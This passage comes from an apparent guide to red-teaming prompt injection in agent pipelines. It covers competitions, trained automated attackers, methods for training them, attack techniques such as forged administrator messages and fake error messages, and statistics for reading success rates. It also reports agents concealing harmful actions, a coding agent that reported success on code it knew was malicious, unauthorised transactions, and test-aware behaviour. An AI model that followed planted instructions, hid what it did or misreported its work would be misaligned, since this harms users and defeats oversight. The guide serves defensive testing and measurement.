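Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both a tool judge and a prompt judge, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge. The tool judge is ordinary code that checks whether the agent took the harmful action, for example by calling a certain tool with certain arguments. The prompt judge is a language model that scores the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. One criterion was always concealment, meaning that the reply must not reveal the planted instruction or the harmful action.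 The organisers removed the planted text from the transcript before the prompt judge read it.

Concealment matters because most users read only the final reply, but requiring it makes the headline rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about 53% of those also passed the prompt judge, which gives the headline 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24% of harmful actions also passed. If nobody reads the payments agent's replies before the money leaves, the 16% figure is more relevant to the valve buyer. Even that may be too low, since participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging.

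Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 2025 competition showed a similar pattern. A team that can develop attacks against only one model should therefore choose the most robust one available, then try those attacks on the others. One family of nearly identical texts, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

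CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such events reveal what dedicated attackers can find in models that already withstand known attacks. The Arena's design does limit what its numbers mean for a pipeline:

- The attacker had one turn and one source. Nobody could adapt to the agent's answer within a conversation, or plant a memory and wait.
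- Participants saw the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do.
- Effort was very uneven. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.
- The organisers asked providers to turn off their extra filters, and they disabled extended reasoning for most models.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That seems right about the attacker's knowledge but not about skill, as a stronger attacker showed within months. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition quarterly with new scenarios and current models.

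### How to train an automated attacker

The simplest automated attacker is an ordinary language model instructed to write attacks and revise the ones that fail. Reinforcement learning goes further and trains the attacking model. For each task, the attacker writes a group of candidate texts, and the software tries each one on the target. Texts that reach the goal earn a reward, and training adjusts the attacker's parameters to make similar texts more likely.

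This only works if a group contains both successes and failures, because otherwise there is nothing to compare. If each of K texts succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that a group is informative is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With ten texts per group and a 20% success rate, about 89% of groups are informative. At a 0.1% success rate, only 1% are, so nearly all the computing is wasted. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) identifies this as why earlier methods stall against robust models. It uses a curriculum to address the problem, training the attacker on weaker targets first and moving to stronger ones as it improves.

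In self-play, the target learns too. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026. An earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning had already searched for weaknesses in its browser agent, as OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. According to the *GPT-Red* paper, each round of training works as follows:

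1. The software picks a task, such as a coding job or a web search, and one of several defending models.
2. It chooses where the attacker may write, usually a tool's response, and what harm the attacker should cause.
3. The attacker drafts texts, tries them on the defender, reads the results and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by altering something an outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
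5. The software inserts the final text, and the defender continues its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward for causing the harm, and the defender for resisting and finishing the user's task. Training then updates both.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders that resisted different attacks, it learned to probe each for its own weaknesses. OpenAI confirmed this in a run with nine defenders, where attacks developed for one model often failed on the others.

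In a separate test of an attacker with no further training, a series of attempts that each used the results of the last succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts. A red team with an ordinary model can apply this by giving the attacker a record of its failures.

### What GPT-Red achieved

OpenAI rebuilt the Arena's scenarios on its own systems, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's post on *GPT-Red* reports that it succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.5, with no special training and only one try, did about as well as the humans.

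Nasr and colleagues found the opposite, that people beat the program, but they measured success differently. They credited hundreds of people with any success that one of them achieved. The paper on GPT-Red compares average success rates, so the 13% probably reflects how often the human texts worked, not how many scenarios a determined group could eventually have broken. GPT-Red could also query the target before submitting. OpenAI cautions that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. But the best program is now probably better than most people at writing an effective text once somebody has chosen the goal and the place to plant it.

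OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working business, a vending machine in its office run by an agent that Andon Labs built. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The pricing attack used forged details to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

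In another trial, GPT-Red tried to get a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data in ten scenarios it had not been trained on. OpenAI ran GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without special attack training three times each. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but on the hard ones GPT-Red kept making progress after GPT-5.5 had stopped. If this holds more generally, the owner of a weakly protected pipeline would gain little from a specially trained attacker.

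OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the rebuilt Arena scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6, with no protection around the model. None of the human attacks from the Arena worked when OpenAI replayed them on GPT-5.6. A team that ran only the replay would have concluded that the scenarios were safe, even though an adaptive attacker still occasionally succeeded.

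In the most favourable result in OpenAI's post, GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Those are attacks in chat messages, so the result is little evidence of how the model handles poisoned sources. The tests on held-out material are more informative. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and also held out whole data sets and the field of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, with a best result of 89%. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, but the gap between 0.05% and these results is a good reason to check which tests a reported rate comes from.

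GPT-Red has been trained less on images and multi-turn attacks. It also usually writes attacks for a position someone else has chosen, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could find a better source to poison.

### Attackers that other red teams can use

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, and training it took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Most pipeline owners will need an attacker that takes less computing. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies from past attacks and needs about ten queries per task. Its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 61.9% of 21 held-out Arena scenarios and against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42.9%.

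*AutoPI* (November 2026) offers the most useful comparison for planning a budget, because it gave most of the attackers about the same amount of computing, including any training. They targeted Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, in 949 AgentDojo scenarios. A scenario counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. The paper also sorts the successful texts into 34 techniques, such as claiming authority, imitating an error message or switching language.

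| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked | GPU-seconds per attempt, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard fixed attack | 10.4% | 5 | not measured |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 42.9% | 31 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, revising the fixed attack | 68.2% | 20 | 0.6 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 14.5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | at least 4.7 |

The attacker that broke the most scenarios used a fairly narrow set of techniques. More than 99% of the successful texts from Climbing the Hill included a claim of authority. A developer who fixed that one weakness might see the success rate fall sharply and wrongly conclude that the agent was secure. Automated attackers have long tended to repeat themselves, as OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* acknowledges. Newer training methods discourage repetition by penalising similar wording, according to *PIPETTE*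 (2026), but two texts can still use the same trick in different words.

AutoPI's lead in coverage calls for some caution, because the list of techniques used to generate its attacks was also used to measure coverage. Coverage also tends to grow with the number of successes. The lead was much smaller in samples of 98 successes each, where AutoPI's broad search covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner covered 20.4.

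All of these attackers did poorly against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model. Out of 97 scenarios, the fixed attack succeeded in four, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill in five each, and each version of AutoPI's longer search in six. Differences of one or two scenarios are too small to show which attacker is best. It's also unclear whether Haiku 5.5 is that secure or the attackers were too weak, since AutoPI used the small Qwen model to write its attacks. A red team that gets similar results can run the same attacker against an older model in a copy of its pipeline. If the attacker fails there too, the problem is probably the attacker or the set-up.

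### Dividing a limited budget

The table compares the three approaches on the points that matter most for planning.

| | Fixed list | Automated attacker | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very low after set-up | From under a GPU-second per attempt to a very large training run | High for a private team; the Arena paid about 15 cents in prizes per attempt, plus running costs |
| Coverage | Only what is on the list | Broad if the search is designed for it, otherwise a few techniques | New goals and routes, but uneven effort |
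| Repeatability | Same texts every time | Same procedure, different texts | Poor, because people learn and teams change |
| What it tends to miss | New attacks and attacks fitted to the target | Anything outside the goals and positions it was given | Weaknesses that take hundreds of dull variations to find |

Even a fixed list of attacks can give different results from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, so the team should run each text more than once before concluding that a weakness is gone.

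A sensible rule is to use the cheapest attacker until it stops finding new weaknesses, then move to a more expensive one, with some human time set aside from the start. For the valve pipeline, that could work as follows:

1. Reserve about a third of the budget for people, so that the automated work cannot use it up.
2. Run the fixed list against all five sources, with false facts as well as planted instructions. If something on the list works, fix it before paying for a cleverer attack.
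3. Point an automated attacker at the highest-ranked sources, e-mail and memory. Try many techniques first, then revise the most promising failures. Stop when another 100 attempts per task bring no new technique and no newly broken task.
4. Give the people the logs, the details of the defences and the jobs that the program was not set up to do. These include believable false invoices, attacks that combine sources, and poison that has to pass through several agents.
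5. Hand the best human attacks back to the program to vary, and add everything that worked to the fixed list.

Nasr and colleagues likewise recommend telling human attackers about the defences. *AutoPI* provides evidence for giving human-written attacks to the automated attacker to revise. On AgentDojo, with 529 attempts per scenario, the automated attacker broke 67.0% of scenarios when it revised the standard fixed attack, which people had written for that benchmark, and 42.9% when it searched through all techniques. On the Arena's scenarios, the same fixed attack was a poor fit and broke none by itself. Revising it broke 12 of the 41 scenarios, and the broad search broke 14. A human-written starting point therefore helps the automated attacker mainly when it was written for the pipeline under test.

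With 30 working days, the valve buyer might spend five on the fixed list, ten on the automated attacker and ten on people, then give the last five to whichever was still finding new weaknesses. These proportions are a judgement, because the studies compare attackers but don't test ways to divide a budget among them. An owner who can't afford human testing can still do the other two kinds, but the report should state that nobody looked for routes the program's designers hadn't thought of.

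## Measuring how often attacks succeed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's safety tests of the model, gives attack success rates of 0.1% and 57% for planted instructions. Both rates are for single attempts on the same product, but the attacker replayed old attacks in the first test and had trained on the test scenarios in the second. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows who attacked, how many times they tried and what the testers counted.

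### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

A scenario combines a user's task (ordering valves), a place for the poison (an e-mailed invoice) and an attacker's goal (a payment to the wrong account). An attempt is one run of a scenario with one planted text. Suppose the valve buyer's red team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and succeeds in 50 of the 1,000 attempts. The success rate per attempt is 5%. If all 50 successes came from two scenarios, the success rate per scenario (the share of scenarios with at least one success) is 10%.

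An attacker who can send e-mails for nothing cares more about the chance of succeeding at least once within k tries. If every try has the same chance of success p, and no try affects another, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(success within k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A rate of 0.5% per attempt looks negligible, but over 200 tries it gives 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

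The formula gives the wrong answer if some scenarios are much weaker than others. The table compares two hypothetical pipelines that have the same success rate per attempt.

| | Two of 20 scenarios fail half the time, the rest never | All 20 scenarios fail 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 5% | 5% |
| Success within 10 tries | 10% | 40% |
| Success within 50 tries | 10% | 92% |

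The owner of the first pipeline should repair two weak spots. The second pipeline has the same weakness throughout, so its owner probably needs a different model or a general safeguard.

Testers can avoid the problem by calculating the rate for each scenario separately and averaging the results. If a scenario ran n times with c successes, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 5 successes in 50 runs and k = 10, this chance is 69%.

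### Where the formula fails

CAISI tried five attacks 25 times each on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% for a single try and 80% for at least one success in 25 tries. If every try had independently had a 57% chance of success, the second figure would have been within a billionth of 100%. Some attacks must therefore have failed almost every time while others succeeded almost every time. For example, five attacks with success rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 25% and 0% would average 57% on one try and 80% over 25.

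Anthropic's coding tests show the same pattern on newer models. Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The third column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to the success rate per attempt.

| Model | Success per attempt | Scenarios the formula predicts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 | 31 |
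| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 with an injection filter | 0.39% | 22 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 18 | 7 |

The formula overestimates success whenever some scenarios are easier to break than others, because extra tries add nothing once a weak scenario has broken, and attacks on resistant ones keep failing. VentureBeat reports an extreme case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Without safeguards, when the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% of the time within 200. If that test had 14 scenarios, as Anthropic's later one did, 11 broke and three withstood 200 tries each.

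An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, since later tries are more likely to succeed. But real attackers may get fewer tries than testers do. As Anthropic notes, each attempt on a live system adds to the risk of discovery.

A red team usually learns more from adding scenarios than from adding tries. With 31 of 40 scenarios broken, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar scenarios that would break is about 62% to 88%, even with 200 tries per scenario. Opus 5's 27 of 40 (67.5%) is inside that range, so the two results hardly distinguish the models.

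### What zero successes prove

If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, so the test doesn't rule out a successful attack by a determined supplier.

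The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the team wrote ten texts and ran each 30 times, it has learned a lot about those ten texts but much less about others. If all ten texts failed, the limit is 26%, so a quarter of similar texts might still work. Whatever the sample size, the limit applies only to attacks like those tried, so the team can't use a thousand failed e-mails with hidden instructions to estimate how often a forged invoice would succeed.

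In Anthropic's test of browser agents, none of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded with its strongest safeguards on. The test made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.3% if all the attempts were independent, but 2.7% if the ten in each scenario were close to repeats of one another. The attacks came from tests against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how the safeguards would hold up against someone who attacked them directly.

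A success rate of zero needs even more careful interpretation when it covers only a subset of attempts. In a test with a stronger version of Shade, no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But a classifier, a program that sorts requests, had diverted about 64% of all requests to an older model because they looked like cyberattacks. The remaining requests may have contained the weaker attacks, in which case the zero overstates Fable 5.1's own resistance.

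A model may also behave better in a test than in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Those audits covered general behavior, not planted instructions, and cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction in which this awareness changed the model's behavior. If it makes an agent more careful, measured attack success rates are too low, which is another reason to make the stand-ins look like real tools and data.

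### Severity by task

CAISI's 57% is an average over five attacker goals with very different consequences. Stealing the user's five largest files for ransom succeeded comparatively rarely but would do great damage. Running a malicious program succeeded frequently, would also have severe consequences, and could enable many other attacks.

The valve buyer could attach a rough cost to each goal. The figures here are invented.

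| Attacker's goal | Success per attempt | Loss if it succeeds | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a rival's quotation | 40% | $500 | $200 |
| Delay a delivery | 20% | $3,000 | $600 |
| Redirect a payment | 2% | $80,000 | $1,600 |

If a new filter cut the first rate from 40% to 10%, the average success rate would fall by almost half, from 21% to 11%, but the total expected loss for one attempt at each goal would fall only from $2,400 to $2,250. Estimates of rare, large losses are mostly guesswork, so the team should publish the success rate for each goal and let readers apply their own loss estimates.

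Goals with several steps need partial scores. In CAISI's ransom task, the agent has to e-mail the files out, delete the originals and the sent message, and then write the ransom demand. An agent that stops after sending the files has not completed the attacker's task, but it has still leaked the data. For a fraudulent payment, the team might record separately whether the agent changed the account number, drafted the transfer and sent it.

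Rates also differ by the kind of work an agent does. Anthropic reports that on the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 tries in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The overall figure was 1.0%. A payments agent that clicks through a bank's website would be at greater risk than one that calls the bank's software directly.

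### The user's task under attack

Poison can do harm even when the attacker's goal fails, for instance if the agent gets confused and never places the order. The team should therefore record two outcomes for each run. Suppose the pipeline completes 90 of 100 clean orders, and 100 poisoned orders turn out like this:

| | Attacker's goal reached | Attacker's goal not reached |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 6 | 70 |
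| User's task not completed | 4 | 20 |

The attack success rate is 10%, but the pipeline completed only 76 orders, 14 fewer than without poison. A supplier who only wanted to disrupt a rival's orders might be satisfied with that drop. The attack is hardest to notice in the six runs where it succeeded and the order was also completed, because the valves arrive as expected. Evaluating a defence also requires both the attack success rate and the number of completed orders, since an agent that stops work whenever it reads an e-mail would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

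The clean baseline should count harmful actions as well as completed work, because agents do some harm even without poisoned data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and the description mentions no planted instructions. When Astra had no policy telling it when to ask for confirmation, it leaked data at a rate of 4.3% and made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%.

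### False alarms and concealment

Real poison is rare, so a filter with a small error rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of 10,000 e-mails are poisoned. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned e-mails and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would raise nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. An employee who has to check about 12 alarms to find one real attack may soon approve them all without reading them.

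The team can only measure false alarms by running plenty of ordinary, clean material through the filter. Some of it should look suspicious but be harmless, such as a supplier's genuine notice of a new bank account. The limit for zero results applies here too, so a filter that raises no false alarms on 300 clean e-mails could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, the rate in this example.

The prompt-injection sections of the Anthropic and OpenAI cards give neither false-alarm rates nor how often agents complete users' tasks under attack, so their attack success rates don't show how much a safeguard interferes with legitimate work. Anthropic says elsewhere in its card that Fable 5.1's classifiers for dangerous uses, which are separate from its injection filter, still block some harmless requests.

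The team should publish both how often attacks succeed and how often they succeed without the agent mentioning the harm. If 30 of 1,000 attempts lead to a false payment, and the agent mentions the changed account number in 12 of those runs, the first rate is 3% and the second is 1.8%. The second rate alone, like the Arena's headline figures, would leave out payments that the agent mentioned too late for anyone to stop.

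### Errors in the scoring

Where ordinary code cannot check the outcome, for example whether a summary repeats a false claim, testers often use a language model as the judge. Its mistakes matter most when success is rare. If the judge recognises a share s of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures, the measured rate m is

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the true success rate is 0.5%, and a judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly accepts 1% of failures, the measured rate is 1.4%. That is nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the apparent successes are errors. With the same judge and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate would be 45.5%, which is close enough for most purposes.

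The measured success rate m can be corrected for the judge's errors with p = (m − f) / (s − f), where p is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and f is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. However, f is hard to estimate, because it requires a sample of attempts that a person has independently marked as failures. Rechecking attempts that the judge called failures measures the successes it missed instead. Even if a person rechecks 300 of these and agrees every time, up to 1% of the attempts the judge calls failures could still be successes.

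*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for jailbreaks, which should carry over to poisoned data. Five models rejudged each apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. This removes many false successes, but it can't recover real ones that the original judge missed. The team should also have a person check a random sample of apparent failures, along with every success if there are few enough.

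Mistakes in the set-up can distort a rate more than a poor judge can. Anthropic corrected one such error in its September card. Gray Swan had labelled earlier runs as "without thinking" (without extended reasoning), but a changed default had switched reasoning on. In the corrected computer-use test, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without, a twentyfold difference. Saving the settings with each run makes such errors much easier to find.

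### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 covered only planted instructions. In all of them, classifiers for cyberattacks and biology were active and could route a request to an older Claude model. The last column shows what changed when Anthropic added safeguards against injection. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguard was a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

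| Test | Attacker | Tries | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1,804 attacks from public competitions, replayed | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade | 200 per scenario | 9.3% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.1%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same scenarios | Stronger Shade | 200 per scenario | 56.9%, 38 scenarios | 12.8%, 36 scenarios |
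| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | 2.6%, 10 scenarios | 0%, none |

The coding attack success rates mostly reflect a model other than Fable 5.1. In the test with the original Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable answered. Customers do get this combination of models, so 9.3% is a fair success rate for the product in that test. It is a poor estimate for Fable 5.1 itself, or for a pipeline whose requests rarely trigger the classifier.

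OpenAI reports that 0.21% of indirect injections by GPT-Red, its automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, averaged over queries. The previous figure was 3.77%. OpenAI doesn't state how many tries GPT-Red had in each scenario or which safeguards were on. It had also trained Astra with the GPT-Red method, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better. For 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, with safeguards on, OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 tries, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

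Astra's 8.5% and Fable 5.1's 1.0% both come from tests that used Gray Swan's attacks and allowed 15 tries. The gap may well be real, but other differences between the tests could have changed its size. The two sets of attacks were not identical, and the systems had different protection. Anthropic's classifiers also passed 23% of Fable's runs to older models, though that made little difference to the success rate. The results may also depend on how much related models were used in the competitions. Attacks tend to fit the models they were written against, which is why Anthropic left such models out of its own comparison.

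Comparing results across different attackers is even less reliable. With the original Shade, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 (2.7%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.3%). With the stronger version, they succeeded more often against Opus 5 (90.9%) than against Fable 5.1 (56.9%). Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in that test, at 19.5%. But when Anthropic switched on the injection filter, Fable 5.1 fell to 12.8% and Sonnet 5 only to 15.8%. Since the ranking of one company's models depends this much on the attacker and the filter, a 0.21% rate from GPT-Red and a 56.9% rate from Shade can't be used to rank two companies.

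These figures date from September 2026. Anthropic released a newer version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI has moved to GPT-6.2. An owner who uses either should test the pipeline again rather than assume the old rates still apply.

### Checklist for reading a published rate

- **What is an attempt?** Check whether the percentage counts single runs, scenarios with at least one success, or success within a stated number of tries.
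- **Who attacked?** A replayed list, a program that trained on the test scenarios and a group of people can give very different rates for the same model.
- **What could the attacker see and change?** Compare this with what a supplier or another realistic attacker could do to the pipeline.
- **Did the poison reach the model?** Runs in which it never arrived should be separate from runs in which the model resisted.
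- **Which system answered?** Look for the exact model version, its reasoning setting, any fallback to another model and every safeguard that was on.
- **How many scenarios were there, and how many successes?** A percentage from 14 scenarios can move by seven points when one of them breaks.
- **If the rate is zero, what is the upper limit?** Divide three by the number of independent attempts, and be sceptical if a few texts account for most of them.
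- **What harm did each success do?** Ask for the rate for each goal, and for partial successes where a goal has several steps.
- **What happened without poison?** The clean baseline should cover both completed tasks and harmful actions.
- **What did the safeguards cost?** A low success rate needs a false-alarm rate and a rate of completed user tasks beside it.
- **Did success require concealment?** If so, the rate of harmful actions is higher than the headline.
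- **Who or what judged the results?** For rates near 1% or below, look for a human check of both successes and failures.

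## Tracing poisoned data from one agent to the next

Most agents in a pipeline read what another agent wrote about the supplier's e-mail or web page, not the original. For example, the payments agent in the valve pipeline receives an account number that the extractor copied from an invoice. The number has the same format as every genuine one, and nothing shows that an outsider supplied it. If testers give the invoice directly to the payments agent, they learn how it handles input from outsiders, but not whether it would accept the same number from the extractor.

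### When a colleague passes on the attack

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models available in mid-2025 to install a malicious program on a test machine, delivering the same commands by three routes. When the user typed the commands, 17 models ran the program at least once. When the commands were in a retrieved document, 15 did. When one agent read the document and passed the commands to a second agent to carry out, all 18 did, including the three that had not run the program when the commands came from a document: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

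These counts don't show how reliably the attack works, because a model was counted if the attack succeeded even once in up to 18 trials per route. It is also unclear whether trust in another agent explains the difference. The second agent's only job was to execute what the first one sent, so the models may just have been doing that job.

A red team can find out which explanation fits its own pipeline by giving the payments agent the same false account number in three forms: a supplier's e-mail, a record that copies the e-mail word for word but lists the extractor as its author, and a record the extractor actually wrote. If the attack succeeds more often with the copied record than with the e-mail, the apparent sender matters. If it succeeds more often still with the extractor's own record, the extractor's rewriting makes the false number more convincing, perhaps by removing an odd phrase.

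### False error reports

Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that reads the others' reports and decides which of them acts next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack on this step. The poisoned web pages and files imitated error messages and claimed that the content would open only if the system ran a program. The agent that read the page reported the supposed error, the orchestrator tried to fix it, and an agent with permission to run code ran the attacker's program. This made the system a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

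The researchers tested three software frameworks with models from 2024. In the attack shown here, a web page redirected the system to a malicious file. Each percentage comes from 60 runs, and a run counts as a success if the system would have executed the attacker's program.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
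| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Standard injection texts from earlier research succeeded in at most 1% of runs on the systems for which the paper gives a result. When the user openly asked for malicious code to be run, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. A tester who had tried only those two attacks would have considered GPT-4o safe in this role. (The Gemini models never refused the open request, so they had no caution for the attack to get around.)

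The rates are out of date, but some of the failures that Triedman and colleagues describe could occur with any model. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run. In another run, the coding agent refused, but the file-reading agent wrote its own malicious program, which a third agent executed. The paper doesn't count such cases, but they show why testers shouldn't credit a pipeline with a refusal until they have checked what the other agents did next.

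In one run, the system executed an attack file that the researchers hadn't meant it to use. They had asked it to describe a harmless file, and after finishing, it explored the folder and found the attack file. A red team should keep its planted items where clean baseline runs can't reach them.

### Logging what each agent did

To trace a marked test record, the team saves every agent's exact input, output and tool calls, with times, and searches them for the mark. It then assigns one of four outcomes to each agent that received the record:

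- **Accepted:** the agent passed on the false information as fact.
- **Altered:** the agent passed it on only in part, or with a warning.
- **Stopped:** the agent neither passed it on nor used it.
- **Acted on:** the agent used it in an action with outside effects, such as a payment.

Suppose the team sends 100 invoices, each with a different false account number, through the valve pipeline. The figures are invented.

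| Agent | Received | Accepted | Altered | Stopped | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Extractor | 100 | 70 | 20 | 10 | – |
| Analyst | 90 | 80 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Buyer | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Payments agent | 85 | – | – | 25 | 60 |

The attack success rate is 60%. The log shows that the extractor attached a warning to 20 invoices, but the analyst dropped most of the warnings and the buyer dropped the rest, so none reached the payments agent. A fixed warning field that no agent can delete might therefore help more than a better extractor. The buyer never stopped anything, so it adds no protection against this attack.

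*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) used a similar log in 950 runs with five models. In one test, a first agent read a poisoned page and saved a summary, and a second agent read the summary and sent a report. With GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek Chat v3 in both positions, the planted token got through every stage in all eight runs. With GPT-5 mini, the token got through in three of 20 runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first agent never copied the token into its summary in 40 runs, so the second agent never faced the attack. Judged by the final report alone, the second agent would have appeared to resist it.

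Mixed pairs suggest that the second agent wasn't what stopped the attack. When GPT-4o mini wrote the summary and Haiku 4.5 read it, the attack succeeded in two of three runs. It failed in all three when Haiku wrote the summary and GPT-4o mini read it. Three runs are weak evidence, but the pattern resembles the memory tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved very few false memories but acted on 60% of those it was given.

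The log also has to cover the whole run. GPT-4o mini usually carried out the planted instruction one step after reading it, while DeepSeek sometimes finished the user's task first and followed the instruction as many as 12 steps later. In a typical compromised run, the right person still received the correct report, so nothing looked wrong to them.

### When the mark disappears

Relying on a unique token can make the tester overcount or undercount compromised agents. An agent that quotes the token while refusing the attack would count as compromised, although Wang checked for such cases by hand and found none. It is harder to notice when an agent drops the token but keeps the instruction or the false claim, because the log will then show that the agent stopped the attack.

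*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a tracker that reduces this risk by combining several comparisons. The tracker first runs the test that takes the least computation, an exact search for the mark. It then looks for shared wording, and after that for text with a similar meaning. Finally, it cuts the source into fragments and compares each one separately, because a short planted passage hardly affects a comparison with a whole web page.

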